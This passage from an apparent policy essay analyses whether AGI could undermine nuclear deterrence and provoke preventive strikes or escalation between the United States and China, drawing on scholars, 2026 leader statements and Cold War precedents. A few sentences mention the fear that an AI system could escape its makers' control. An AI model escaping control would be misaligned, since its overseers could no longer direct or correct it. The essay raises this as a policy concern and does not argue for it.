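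His list of what an attacker must overcome also omits smuggled bombs and torpedoes like Poseidon. Still, the scenario requires no unknown physics, and it exposes a weak point in Fearon's case. A lagging state might know exactly which countermeasures it needed but be unable to afford them. It would probably have warning, because fleets of satellites take years to build and are hard to hide. The state would then have time to respond, but it would also face a deadline, because Pimpale thinks attacks on the leader's AI program would work only if they came early.

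### Genius and speed on the battlefield

Short of nuclear war, an army equipped with AGI might outthink and outpace its opponents. Alex Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that this would be as decisive as it sounds. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the university's Perry World House, he argues that armies have already learned to deny clever enemies easy victories, for example by being unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road and the defender can block only one. If the attacker flips a coin, even the most intelligent defender will guess wrong half the time. Fearon makes the same point about a general who privately picks his line of attack at random.

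Weisiger gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan worked brilliantly, but the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects that newly deployed military AI would have blind spots that enemies could exploit.

Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Equipment doesn't survive long where both sides have so much firepower, so an AGI-run army would need constant resupply, and the pace of its factories would limit its advances. Weisiger also says AGI would have no reliable way to get around an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. This is a little too strong, because the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian equipment that was not connected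 to the internet. But disabling a nuclear power's whole military would be much harder than getting a worm into one plant.

These points weaken Aschenbrenner's analogy with Iraq. Weisiger agrees that an army unprepared for modern war should not fight an elite opponent in the open, as Iraq roughly did. But he expects a smaller gap between a force with AGI and an advanced force without it, and a state that has just lost a leading data center would very likely have an advanced force. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. And military victory did not let the United States impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan or, later, on Iraq, so Weisiger thinks even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not let a state get its way in everyday disputes.

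### Espionage and imitation

A lead also has to last long enough to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that overturning nuclear deterrence would require gaining a very large lead in AI quickly. They argue that rivals could prevent this by sabotage or, given current security, by stealing the leader's models.

If security at American labs does not improve, the first country to build AGI may have only a brief lead. Aschenbrenner provides some of the best evidence for this, though his aim is to argue for locking down the labs. He writes that it would be trivial for China to infiltrate them, and that China could steal a finished automated AI researcher, run it with less caution and reach superintelligence first. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default,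 held back mainly by a shortage of computing power.

Being first may also matter less than using the technology well. Mitre draws this lesson from the history of military innovation, and Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans win the race, then steal the results and use them faster. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two economic views, one that rivals will invest and imitate until an early lead erodes, and the other that AGI could let a leader entrench itself permanently. It also offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one.

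Theft would do less for a country that has just lost its data centers. If Brundage is right that a lack of computing power holds followers back, the strike has made that shortage worse, and espionage can't replace the lost computing power.

### Capabilities nobody can foresee

Fearon and Weisiger both reason from weapons and tactics that people understand. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that some superweapons are "unknown unknowns," and that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods.

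Fearon calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball," after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He works through several examples. If AGI could hack the nuclear command system, a country could disconnect the system. If AGI could then brainwash the people who run the system, or the country's leaders, he isn't sure what anyone could do, but he also isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems by then. If AGI built a perfect missile shield, the country could smuggle its bombs in. If AGI could detect every smuggler, he writes, "that would really be something."

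He does propose some limits that should apply to any intelligence. It can't break the laws of physics or predict a coin flip it has no information about. It also can't reliably predict how a war would unfold, because too many small events affect the result. And even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, training and thousands of disputed decisions to become a working force.

His main objection is the practical one that policy analysis can't proceed if AGI might do anything at all, because no defense could be adequate. The only rational course would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

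This is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited powers, but it doesn't show that such powers are impossible. The gorilla comparison is also flawed, because gorillas never had weapons that could destroy human cities, and the Aztecs couldn't retaliate against Spain. A nuclear state has weapons that can destroy its rival's cities, and the rival's AGI would have to neutralize nearly all of them. That shifts the burden of proof toward those who think AGI would be decisive, without making p zero.

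In his practical objection, Fearon presents the use of force against all AGI work as the absurd result of a bad premise, but a frightened leader could accept both the premise and the result.

### What leaders believe and what they can know

Mueller's point that beliefs matter more than the technology therefore holds even if Fearon is right on every technical question. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the editors draw the same conclusion: a disarming strike might be technically impossible, but a state could still attack because it feared that a rival was close to achieving one. Weisiger, a skeptic, agrees. He thinks military AGI would be politically destabilizing only if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it. Pimpale expects that states afraid of losing their deterrent would shorten their decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning, even before anyone had built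 the systems they feared.

Fearon doesn't expect a leader to calmly plan a first strike just because AGI seemed to improve the odds. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other may strike first. A state that has just lost data centers is already in that kind of crisis.

Sarah Kreps adds a reason leaders might struggle to correct their beliefs. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which states that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assume the worst and fear that waiting will leave them facing a stronger enemy. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to assess than a missile force because progress is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. She therefore thinks the danger lies in the uncertain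 years before AGI arrives, and that faster and more visible progress might be safer because governments would come to share the same expectations. Brundage disagrees about speed because he thinks it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

Kreps expected this ambiguous period to last a long time, with full AGI 15 to 30 years away. That timeline already looks slow. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few say it has already arrived. Disagreement over whether AGI exists yet is a fairly clear example of the ambiguity she describes. Her solution also requires that governments can observe one another's training runs and test results, but a government whose data centers have just been bombed has reason to hide those that remain.

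Kreps mostly fears miscalculation about rivals, so her argument only partly supports the claim about stakes. But the same uncertainty affects estimates of what AGI is worth. Two advisers who agreed on every fact about the strike could still put p at 0.05 and 0.6, and neither could prove the other wrong before AGI exists.

### Whether skeptical advice would reach a leader in a crisis

Even if Fearon is right, someone has to persuade a head of government of it, perhaps within a day or two of the attack. The officers who run the nuclear forces may be best placed to do so. They know how often anyone has tracked their submarines and how well their codes work, so they could say with authority that the deterrent is intact now. They would be much less convincing about whether it will be intact in two years, when the danger would come from a technology outside their field. An 80,000 Hours interview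 with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who write about AI and nuclear deterrence, includes the remark that nuclear specialists aren't necessarily up to date with the latest AI. AI researchers presumably know just as little about submarine patrols.

Advisers also have reasons to lean toward alarm. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from the fair observation that nobody can know how AI will develop or how it will change national security. Planning for the worst is sensible in peacetime, when it means taking precautions. After a strike, the same habit could favor escalation, unless the advisers were equally pessimistic about where escalation would lead. An adviser who doubted that AGI would be decisive would also have to explain why the attacker had just risked nuclear war over something unimportant. The reply that the attacker may have been wrong too is logically sound,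 but it probably wouldn't be very persuasive right after a strike.

Many leaders, however, may start out skeptical. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it, which lowers the risk of preventive war. A leader who had never taken AGI seriously would not need Fearon's arguments to be skeptical, and would probably treat the strike like an attack on any other expensive buildings.

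### How much a small chance of subjection should weigh

Skeptical advice would probably reduce a leader's fear without removing it, and the remaining fear could still be a problem. A leader who has doubts at every step might give a 40 percent chance that the rival will reach AGI with a lead that theft and imitation don't quickly erase, a 30 percent chance that such a lead would yield weapons able to defeat her deterrent, and a 40 percent chance that the rival would deploy them before her own forces could adapt. Multiplying these gives a p of about 5 percent.

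If subjection is 60 percent as bad as nuclear war (L = 60) and escalation raises the probability of avoiding it by 0.3 (g = 0.3), the earlier inequality implies that, with p at 5 percent, she should accept an added risk of nuclear war of up to about 0.9 percentage points. With p at 60 percent, the limit would be 10.8 points. Her skepticism cuts the tolerable risk to a twelfth, which should rule out missile strikes on the attacker's homeland. She could still put nuclear forces on alert or hit one remote base if her generals say that the step adds only half a percentage point. Twenty such steps carry a cumulative risk of nearly 10 percent.

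In a crisis, nobody could distinguish a step that adds 0.5 points of risk, which passes her test, from one that adds 1.5, which fails it. So at low values of p, her decision would depend largely on errors in an estimate that her advisers had more or less guessed.

Anyone who argues that even a tiny chance of permanent subjection should outweigh everything else must also count a tiny chance of nuclear war, a risk that escalation creates right away. The danger from a rival's AGI is further off, and if Fearon is right about decoys, hidden submarines and smuggled bombs, the threatened state can use the time before then to reduce it. A leader who had heard that part of his argument would at least know of an alternative to attacking.

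## What American and Chinese leaders appear to believe

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two countries at the front of AI development, both spoke about AI repeatedly in 2026 and clearly consider it very important. There is much less evidence that either expects the first country with AGI to dominate the others permanently, which is the belief that the argument about escalation depends on.

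### What would count as evidence

A president might think of AI the way earlier presidents thought of oil or electricity. He would expect falling behind to reduce his country's growth, exports and military strength, but he would also expect the country to be able to catch up later. He would want to win and might spend heavily to do so, without believing that the winner would control the loser. Slogans about winning the AI race fit this view as well as they fit a belief that the winner would dominate permanently.

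Politicians also have ordinary reasons to exaggerate. Talk of a race can attract investment, justify deregulation or make opponents look weak on a foreign rival. Better evidence of what leaders believe comes from acts that involve sacrifice or risk, such as burying data centers, taking control of AI companies, giving up large export revenues, or announcing a red line that would be humiliating to abandon.

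A leader's spending can be much better evidence of belief in lasting dominance through AGI than the leader's statements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that a certain leader holds this belief. If 80 percent of believers and 50 percent of nonbelievers would say that their country must win the race, hearing the leader say it raises the estimate only to 29 percent. Now suppose that 30 percent of believers but only 3 percent of nonbelievers would spend hundreds of billions of dollars burying data centers. Seeing the leader do this raises the estimate from 20 to 71 percent. Seeing that the leader hasn't done it lowers the estimate only to 15 percent, because most believers wouldn't do it either.

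Even actions that take money or time can mislead observers about what leaders believe. Mueller points out, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that the more a government values reaching AGI first, the more it will mind the delays that come with protecting its data centers. A government that firmly believes in a decisive AGI advantage might therefore leave them exposed to save time, while a skeptical one might harden them simply because they are expensive and Iran has shown that drones can hit them. The absence of a red line is also weak evidence that a leader doesn't care. Mueller says leaders dislike rigid commitments because they want room to maneuver, and a precise red line shows an opponent how far it can safely go.

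What a leader lets a rival have may be more revealing. A leader who expects the race to decide which country rules the other should be very reluctant to sell the rival anything that helps it win.

### Trump on winning

On September 13, 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown the day before. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

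Trump's remark could summarize the belief in lasting dominance, but it is also nearly a tautology. He did not mention AGI, say how long the winner's advantage would last or describe what would happen to the loser. In the same conversation he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never occur. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he then complained of a conspiracy against the technology and repeated that the United States had to keep its lead.

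The expectation that AI will make a leader supreme and the fear of losing control of it usually go together, because both assume machines far more capable than people, although a leader can hold the first without the second. Rendall and colleagues observe that the administration has announced that it is seeking "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. A government that expected to build one soon would have a selfish reason to care, because a system that nobody controlled would not give it dominance. The administration's lack of interest is therefore weak evidence that it has a valuable industry in mind rather than a superintelligence.

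Staffing cuts provide similar evidence. In early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting office targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. Rendall and colleagues say this meant dismissing most federal employees working on AI, including those working on AI safety. A government preparing for a contest over permanent supremacy would presumably have exempted them. But the cuts were so indiscriminate that they may not have reflected any view of AI.

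Trump's support for data centers is better evidence that he takes the race seriously, because it is politically risky. Superville and Tang describe growing public anger in both parties over lost farmland, water use and electricity bills. Candidates of both parties avoided the issue before the November midterms, but Trump kept backing construction. But data centers also bring investment and building work, so a president with no opinion about AGI could have made the same choice.

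The American administration's vocabulary is a poor guide to what its leaders believe. Officials now say "super intelligence," or SI, where others say "artificial intelligence," and a September executive order told federal agencies to do the same. An official who mentions SI may therefore mean a customer-service chatbot or a system that surpasses humans at nearly everything.

### The Manhattan Project proposal and controls on companies

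The belief appears much more clearly in a 2024 recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a secret and very expensive government program that built the first atomic bombs, so the commission presumably expects more from an AGI version than faster economic growth.

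But the commission can only advise. A president who shared its view would probably want the government to direct the leading laboratories and keep their work secret. Delaney notes that independent private companies still make many key decisions about American AI, though he expects the government to get more involved if China begins to sabotage them.

The US government has already intervened in how companies release their models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let officials examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models, which returned on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, describes the result as effectively a licensing system.

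Forcing an American company to withdraw its best products is a serious step, and it shows that officials consider some models too dangerous or too valuable to leave entirely to the market. But a government worried about hackers or terrorists would also want the power to force a withdrawal, so this doesn't show that officials expect AGI to determine who dominates. A government interested only in speed might not want that power, although controlling a model's release need not slow work on its successor.

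### Selling chips to a rival

American export policy does not fit well with a belief that AGI would give a decisive advantage. A shortage of computing power is widely thought to be China's main handicap, yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips. For example, Chinese customers can buy Nvidia's H200 under license. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

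Officials could support the sales and still believe in a decisive advantage. They might hope that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips and give up on building their own, or think that the H200 is far enough behind the best American chips to be harmless. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls it a second-tier chip and credits Trump with a "very firm line" against selling anything better. But it would be strange to sell even second-tier chips if a lead of a few months could decide everything.

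On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The owners of those data centers will lose some customers, and the new restrictions partly answer the criticism that Washington sells its rival what it needs. But a government might do the same to protect its lead in any military technology, so the restrictions don't show that American leaders expect AGI to give a decisive advantage.

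Bessent's explanations are also fairly ordinary. He says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. He also says the United States wants to reduce its risks from trade with China without separating the two economies. Someone who expected the loser of the race to lose its independence might well want more separation than that.

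The evidence fits an American president who badly wants to win and has not thought much about what winning would mean. This is a guess about him alone, and his advisers may have more definite views, which he might adopt in a crisis.

### Xi and the wide use of AI

In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called it a new engine of economic growth and encouraged countries to develop it through open source and cooperation. He also said it should always remain under human control and should not be "a solo performance by a single country."

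The technologies Xi compared to AI all spread. Britain gained a great deal from industrializing first, but other countries caught up. A Chinese leader could also draw a darker lesson from the comparison, because China's failure to industrialize left it at the mercy of countries that had. When Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI," he was talking about poorer countries' access to the technology, not about any threat to China.

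It is hard to tell from the speech what Xi believes. He was addressing foreign delegates and celebrating a new international AI organization based in Shanghai. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls. A country that is behind benefits when the leading country shares its technology, so Xi had reason to praise openness even if he privately thought that the winner would rule the world. Trump had an equally obvious reason to praise winning, since his country is ahead.

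Chinese policy is better evidence than the speech. The government's main program, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through the existing economy. Xi linked it to manufacturing and to smart devices in people's homes, and he valued the core industries of the "smart economy" at one trillion yuan or more (roughly $140 billion). He also cited China's fifteenth five-year plan, which began in 2026, as a guide to economic and social development, but he did not mention AGI when he described these plans.

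A leader who expected one breakthrough to bring a decisive advantage would probably concentrate his country's scarce chips on a few huge training runs. Using the chips in factories, hospitals and phones makes more sense if the benefits come from adoption. A country can pursue both strategies, however. Widespread use brings AI companies revenue and engineers that they could later use in a race, and Xi also called for planning ahead for the industries of the future.

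China's open-source models are a further sign that Beijing isn't racing toward a monopoly. If Xi thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate all others, he would have reason to keep Chinese methods secret. But a country that is behind has few secrets the leading country needs, and it gains influence by giving models away. According to yam News, analysts at a Washington think tank expect China's open and inexpensive models to extend its reach abroad.

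Spending is harder to interpret. In September 2026, yam News carried a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend nearly a trillion yuan on AI data centers and add five to six gigawatts of capacity in Inner Mongolia. An investment of that size shows that ByteDance expects AI to be extremely profitable, but it reveals little about what Xi expects, except that he is presumably willing to let the company build.

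China's chip purchases may be the best evidence of what its leaders believe. Bessent says Chinese customers have placed few orders for the H200 because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If so, China is giving up computing power now in return for independence later. That trade is sensible if the government expects a long competition, but it would be a terrible mistake if the government expected somebody to reach AGI within two years and then dominate.

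That inference has several weaknesses. Bessent was defending American policy and had reason to play down how much the sales help China. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, at least until November, so they may have needed the H200 less than their orders suggest. A government that was very afraid of the United States might also refuse American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at the decisive moment.

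### Doubts about the race

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They also see little sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear programs under far more secrecy and control than the United States or China now applies to AI.

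Rendall and colleagues draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies how people talk about the AI race. He concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating deliberately. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and profit from policies that speed it up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for instance, has stressed the importance of measures that help American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation inflated foreign threats.

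Their case is fairly strong as a description of what China has shown so far, but weaker as evidence of what Xi privately thinks, because the Chinese leadership debates such questions in secret. A secret AGI program could hardly hide its power stations, but seeing them would not prove that the program existed, because the same power stations would serve AI Plus.

If Americans are the main promoters of the story of an AGI race, they are also the people most likely to believe that AGI is decisive. Officials who have spent years hearing that China is racing for permanent dominance would probably interpret a Chinese strike on an American data center as part of that race, even if China struck for another reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh's skepticism about Chinese intentions would then be correct, but it would not restrain the United States.

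Chinese skepticism may not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American story about AI takes hold. The American president keeps saying that whoever wins AI wins, and his government keeps cutting off China's supply of chips, so Chinese leaders may conclude that he means it.

Rendall and colleagues claim both that leaders consider superintelligence science fiction and that they might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. These claims are compatible if they apply at different times. Leaders may ignore the danger while it is hypothetical and take extreme risks once it seems real. Rendall and colleagues say leaders would be especially likely to take such risks if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

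### Following instead of racing

China may also have decided that it does not need to be first. Mueller suggests a strategy of letting the Americans win and then making better use of their work. Under that strategy, attacking American laboratories would be counterproductive, because it would destroy research China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Beijing may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

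Fast following makes sense only for a government that expects an American lead to be short or not very useful. Such a government can think AI matters enormously, and spend accordingly, while rejecting the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently. AI Plus fits this approach well. So does Xi's preference for open source, since a follower gains more from other people's published work than it loses by publishing its own.

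China's approach of following the United States depends on conditions that the United States can change. Delaney points out that even with copies of the best American models, China might be unable to compete because it has less computing power. The November restrictions on renting chips abroad worsen that shortage, and tighter security at American laboratories would make copying harder. If Chinese leaders came to think that they could no longer follow because the United States had cut off access to its technology, they might start to worry about who reaches AGI first.

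A strike on Chinese data centers could have the same effect much faster.

### Whether China expects to lose its power

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment in a future where only the United States has superintelligence. This estimate is compatible with the view that Xi is not especially worried today. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow considerably over the coming years as AI becomes more capable and has more obvious effects on the world.

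He thinks China would come to expect this, first because of the same two fears that underlie MAIM, that the American lead will keep widening and that an American system will escape control. He adds that China has capable spies and a strong incentive to watch American laboratories closely, so it is likely to know roughly what they have built.

Delaney concedes that China could follow American progress accurately and still misjudge its effect on the balance of power, which is much harder to predict than the progress is to follow. He also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that the large language models behind current chatbots will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could be working on other designs when an American superintelligence arrives.

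The pace of progress also matters. Delaney thinks that if the transition to superintelligence lasted months to years, China would have both a reason to worry and time to act. A much faster transition might end before China had formed a belief about it. As he says, the size of the gap is what matters, and reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme.

He doubts that China would expect to lose its power, mainly because the nuclear deterrent might survive even an early superintelligence. Fearon makes a similar argument. He also thinks the Chinese establishment may find speculation about decisive advantage too futuristic to take seriously, and Rendall and colleagues expect much the same of policymakers generally.

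Chinese leaders could also believe that the United States would be able to dominate them but expect it not to try. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that also keeps the winner's losses small. Even if the United States was sure to win a confrontation with China, it might lose trade, growth and perhaps a few cities, so it might prefer to leave China alone. But he doubts that Chinese leaders would count on this, because they know well that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as threats to its core interests.

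The 70 percent figure is based more on what China ought to conclude than on anything Chinese leaders have said. Delaney treats China as a single actor that collects good intelligence and reasons well from it, which he considers a somewhat accurate simplification. Large governments often reason less well, especially about a technology that has no precedent, so the real figure may be lower. But a strike on Chinese data centers would convince many of the doubters that the United States is hostile.

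### The Trump–Xi talks on AI

Trump and Xi have discussed AI directly several times in 2026. When they met in May, according to yam News, they discussed safety guardrails and agreed to set up a channel for further talks. On September 20, days before Xi visited Washington, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion excluded chip export controls.

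Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) also describes a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries and a meeting on AI in November. Wu reports no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating. The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

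During the visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add more guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was more positive about cooperation in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and he said the talks would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

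The two leaders went a little further in Shenzhen on November 19, where they agreed on basic safety measures, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but they did not define it. Bessent announced afterward that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation and would not let AI launch one by itself. Disputes over chips and export controls remained, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

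These agreements are weak evidence of whether either man thinks AGI will be decisive. Any leader would want humans to keep command of his army, and an alert channel requires almost no sacrifice. The reported agreements include neither limits on training runs nor inspections of data centers. Either one would be a much better test, because a leader who expected AGI to be decisive would insist on such measures for his rival or fight hard to avoid them himself.

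Xi's apparent interest in superintelligence may be the clearest sign of change in China in 2026, but the evidence is thin because it comes from Trump's account of a private conversation, in which the American side uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Xi had already asked publicly in July how people should get along with "thinking machines." That suggests some concern about control, which a leader can have without expecting the machines' owner to dominate other countries.

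Public positions can also change quickly. Trump discussed guardrails in May, complained of a conspiracy against AI in mid-September, made an agreement on AI incidents less than two weeks later, and accepted "minimum guardrails" in November. His private beliefs may not have changed during those six months, so a single statement from that period would be a poor basis for predicting what he would do after an attack.

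### How quickly belief could change

Leaders who do not now think AGI would be decisive might change their minds within weeks of a visible breakthrough. Suppose a leader puts the probability that AGI is decisive at 5 percent, then learns that a rival's AI has taken over nearly all of its own development and is improving every month. If this development is ten times as likely when AGI is decisive as when it is not, his estimate should rise to about 34 percent. Using the earlier calculation's values of 60 for subjection and 0.1 for the added nuclear risk, that is just enough to make escalation worthwhile if it improves his chances by 0.5. A more ordinary success, such as an impressive new model, might be only twice as likely when AGI is decisive, and would raise his estimate to less than 10 percent.

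The same breakthrough could also make escalation less useful, since a rival that far ahead might be harder to stop.

Many breakthroughs, such as an AI that designs better drugs or breaks into secure networks, would also show that AI matters without showing whether the country that owns it can keep its lead. To judge that, a leader would have to watch how long rivals take to catch up. If Chinese companies matched each American advance within a few months, both governments should believe less in permanent dominance, even if the advances were spectacular. A breakthrough that nobody else could reproduce for two years would be much more frightening.

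Leaders' beliefs might also change slowly at first and then suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI to code new AI systems is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. Leaders have so far seen this happen without treating it as an emergency. Delaney expects that the United States could keep adding data centers and enlarging training runs in steps that are each too small to alarm China into acting. Governments can get used to gradual changes like these until something draws their attention to how far they have gone.

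A surprise would most affect a leader whose experts had ruled it out. If influential Chinese researchers really are more skeptical of current methods, an American success with those methods would discredit the advisers most likely to urge calm. Mueller expects that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. If it appeared sooner, a frightened government might also dismiss his prediction of slow spread, even though that prediction could still be right.

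Delaney cites mutual assured destruction as proof that strategic thinking can change quickly, since the idea would have sounded absurd in the 1930s and was familiar to both superpowers by the 1960s. But that change took decades and two atomic bombings, and leaders had years to get used to nuclear weapons before both sides could destroy each other. A government that first came to believe in a decisive AGI advantage after a rival's breakthrough, or after missiles had hit its own data centers, might have only days to adjust.

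## How governments and wargame players have acted when a rival was pulling ahead

Governments have often feared that a rival was about to leave them behind, though never because of AGI. These cases can test two parts of the argument separately: whether fear of a lasting shift in power leads a state to attack, and whether a state escalates after an enemy wrecks a program it prized. No case tests both together, because no nuclear power has ever attacked and destroyed a program that another nuclear power thought decisive.

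### Declining powers

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that the states most likely to start a major war are dominant military powers that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany in 1914 is his best-known example. It had the strongest army in Europe, but its leaders expected Russia to overtake it within a few years. In his account, leaders don't necessarily go straight to war, but they accept riskier policies as the expected decline gets steeper, including crises that could get out of hand.

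Other declining powers behaved differently. Britain accommodated the United States around 1900, and the Soviet Union gave up its empire in Eastern Europe with almost no fighting. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell sharply relative to its rivals. The declining power responded by cutting its commitments in at least 11 of these cases, and perhaps as many as 15.

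That record gives reason to doubt that decline usually causes war. But most of the declining powers in it were losing a place or two in the rankings over several years and could hope to recover. A leader who expected AGI to make the rankings permanent would have no such hope, so the record is a weaker guide to how that leader would act.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The United States after 1945 was in almost exactly the position Copeland describes. It alone had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew this would not last. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, they could estimate when the advantage would end. NSC 68, the main statement of American strategy in 1950, projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack.

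Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union first. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for the United States to be ready to start a war for the sake of peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat matured. The head of the Army, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this went against everything the country stood for. President Eisenhower had worried privately about the cost of deterrence in 1953, but his administration formally rejected preventive war by the end of 1954.

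NSC 68 rejected a surprise attack partly on moral grounds, saying that many Americans would find it repugnant. It also said that an attack was unlikely to work. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon had reached a similar conclusion in 1949. The committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not force Moscow to surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

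In the earlier inequality, g was small. American leaders also had a good alternative, which was to build more bombs. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that fear of the shifting balance reached much higher levels of government than the public statements suggest. He thinks it made Washington more willing to escalate the war in Korea once rearmament had strengthened its forces. So the fear affected policy, but it didn't lead to a preventive attack.

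The American case has one big difference from a race to AGI. The worst that Washington expected from a successful Soviet program was that both countries would be able to destroy each other, whereas a state losing a race to AGI might fear subjection to a rival it could no longer hurt.

### China's nuclear program, 1963 to 1969

President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be one of the worst events of the decade, and his administration considered using force to prevent it (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on limiting the Chinese program, perhaps by joint action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American planners looked at air strikes, sabotage and a commando raid from Taiwan.

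By 1964, American officials were less inclined to attack China's nuclear program, partly because Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia very much. China would still be vulnerable to American retaliation. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the following month.

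This is some of the better evidence that belief matters. The Chinese program kept advancing, yet officials became less interested in destroying it as they came to think it mattered less. But the expected downsides and the lack of Soviet help also discouraged an attack, so Robert Johnson's analysis may have mostly given the president's advisers a respectable reason for what they already preferred.

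Striking the nuclear sites seemed too provocative to the advisers in peacetime, but they wanted to reconsider it if the United States found itself at war with China for some other reason. A state whose data centers have just been bombed is no longer at peace, so peacetime restraint offers only limited reassurance about how it would act.

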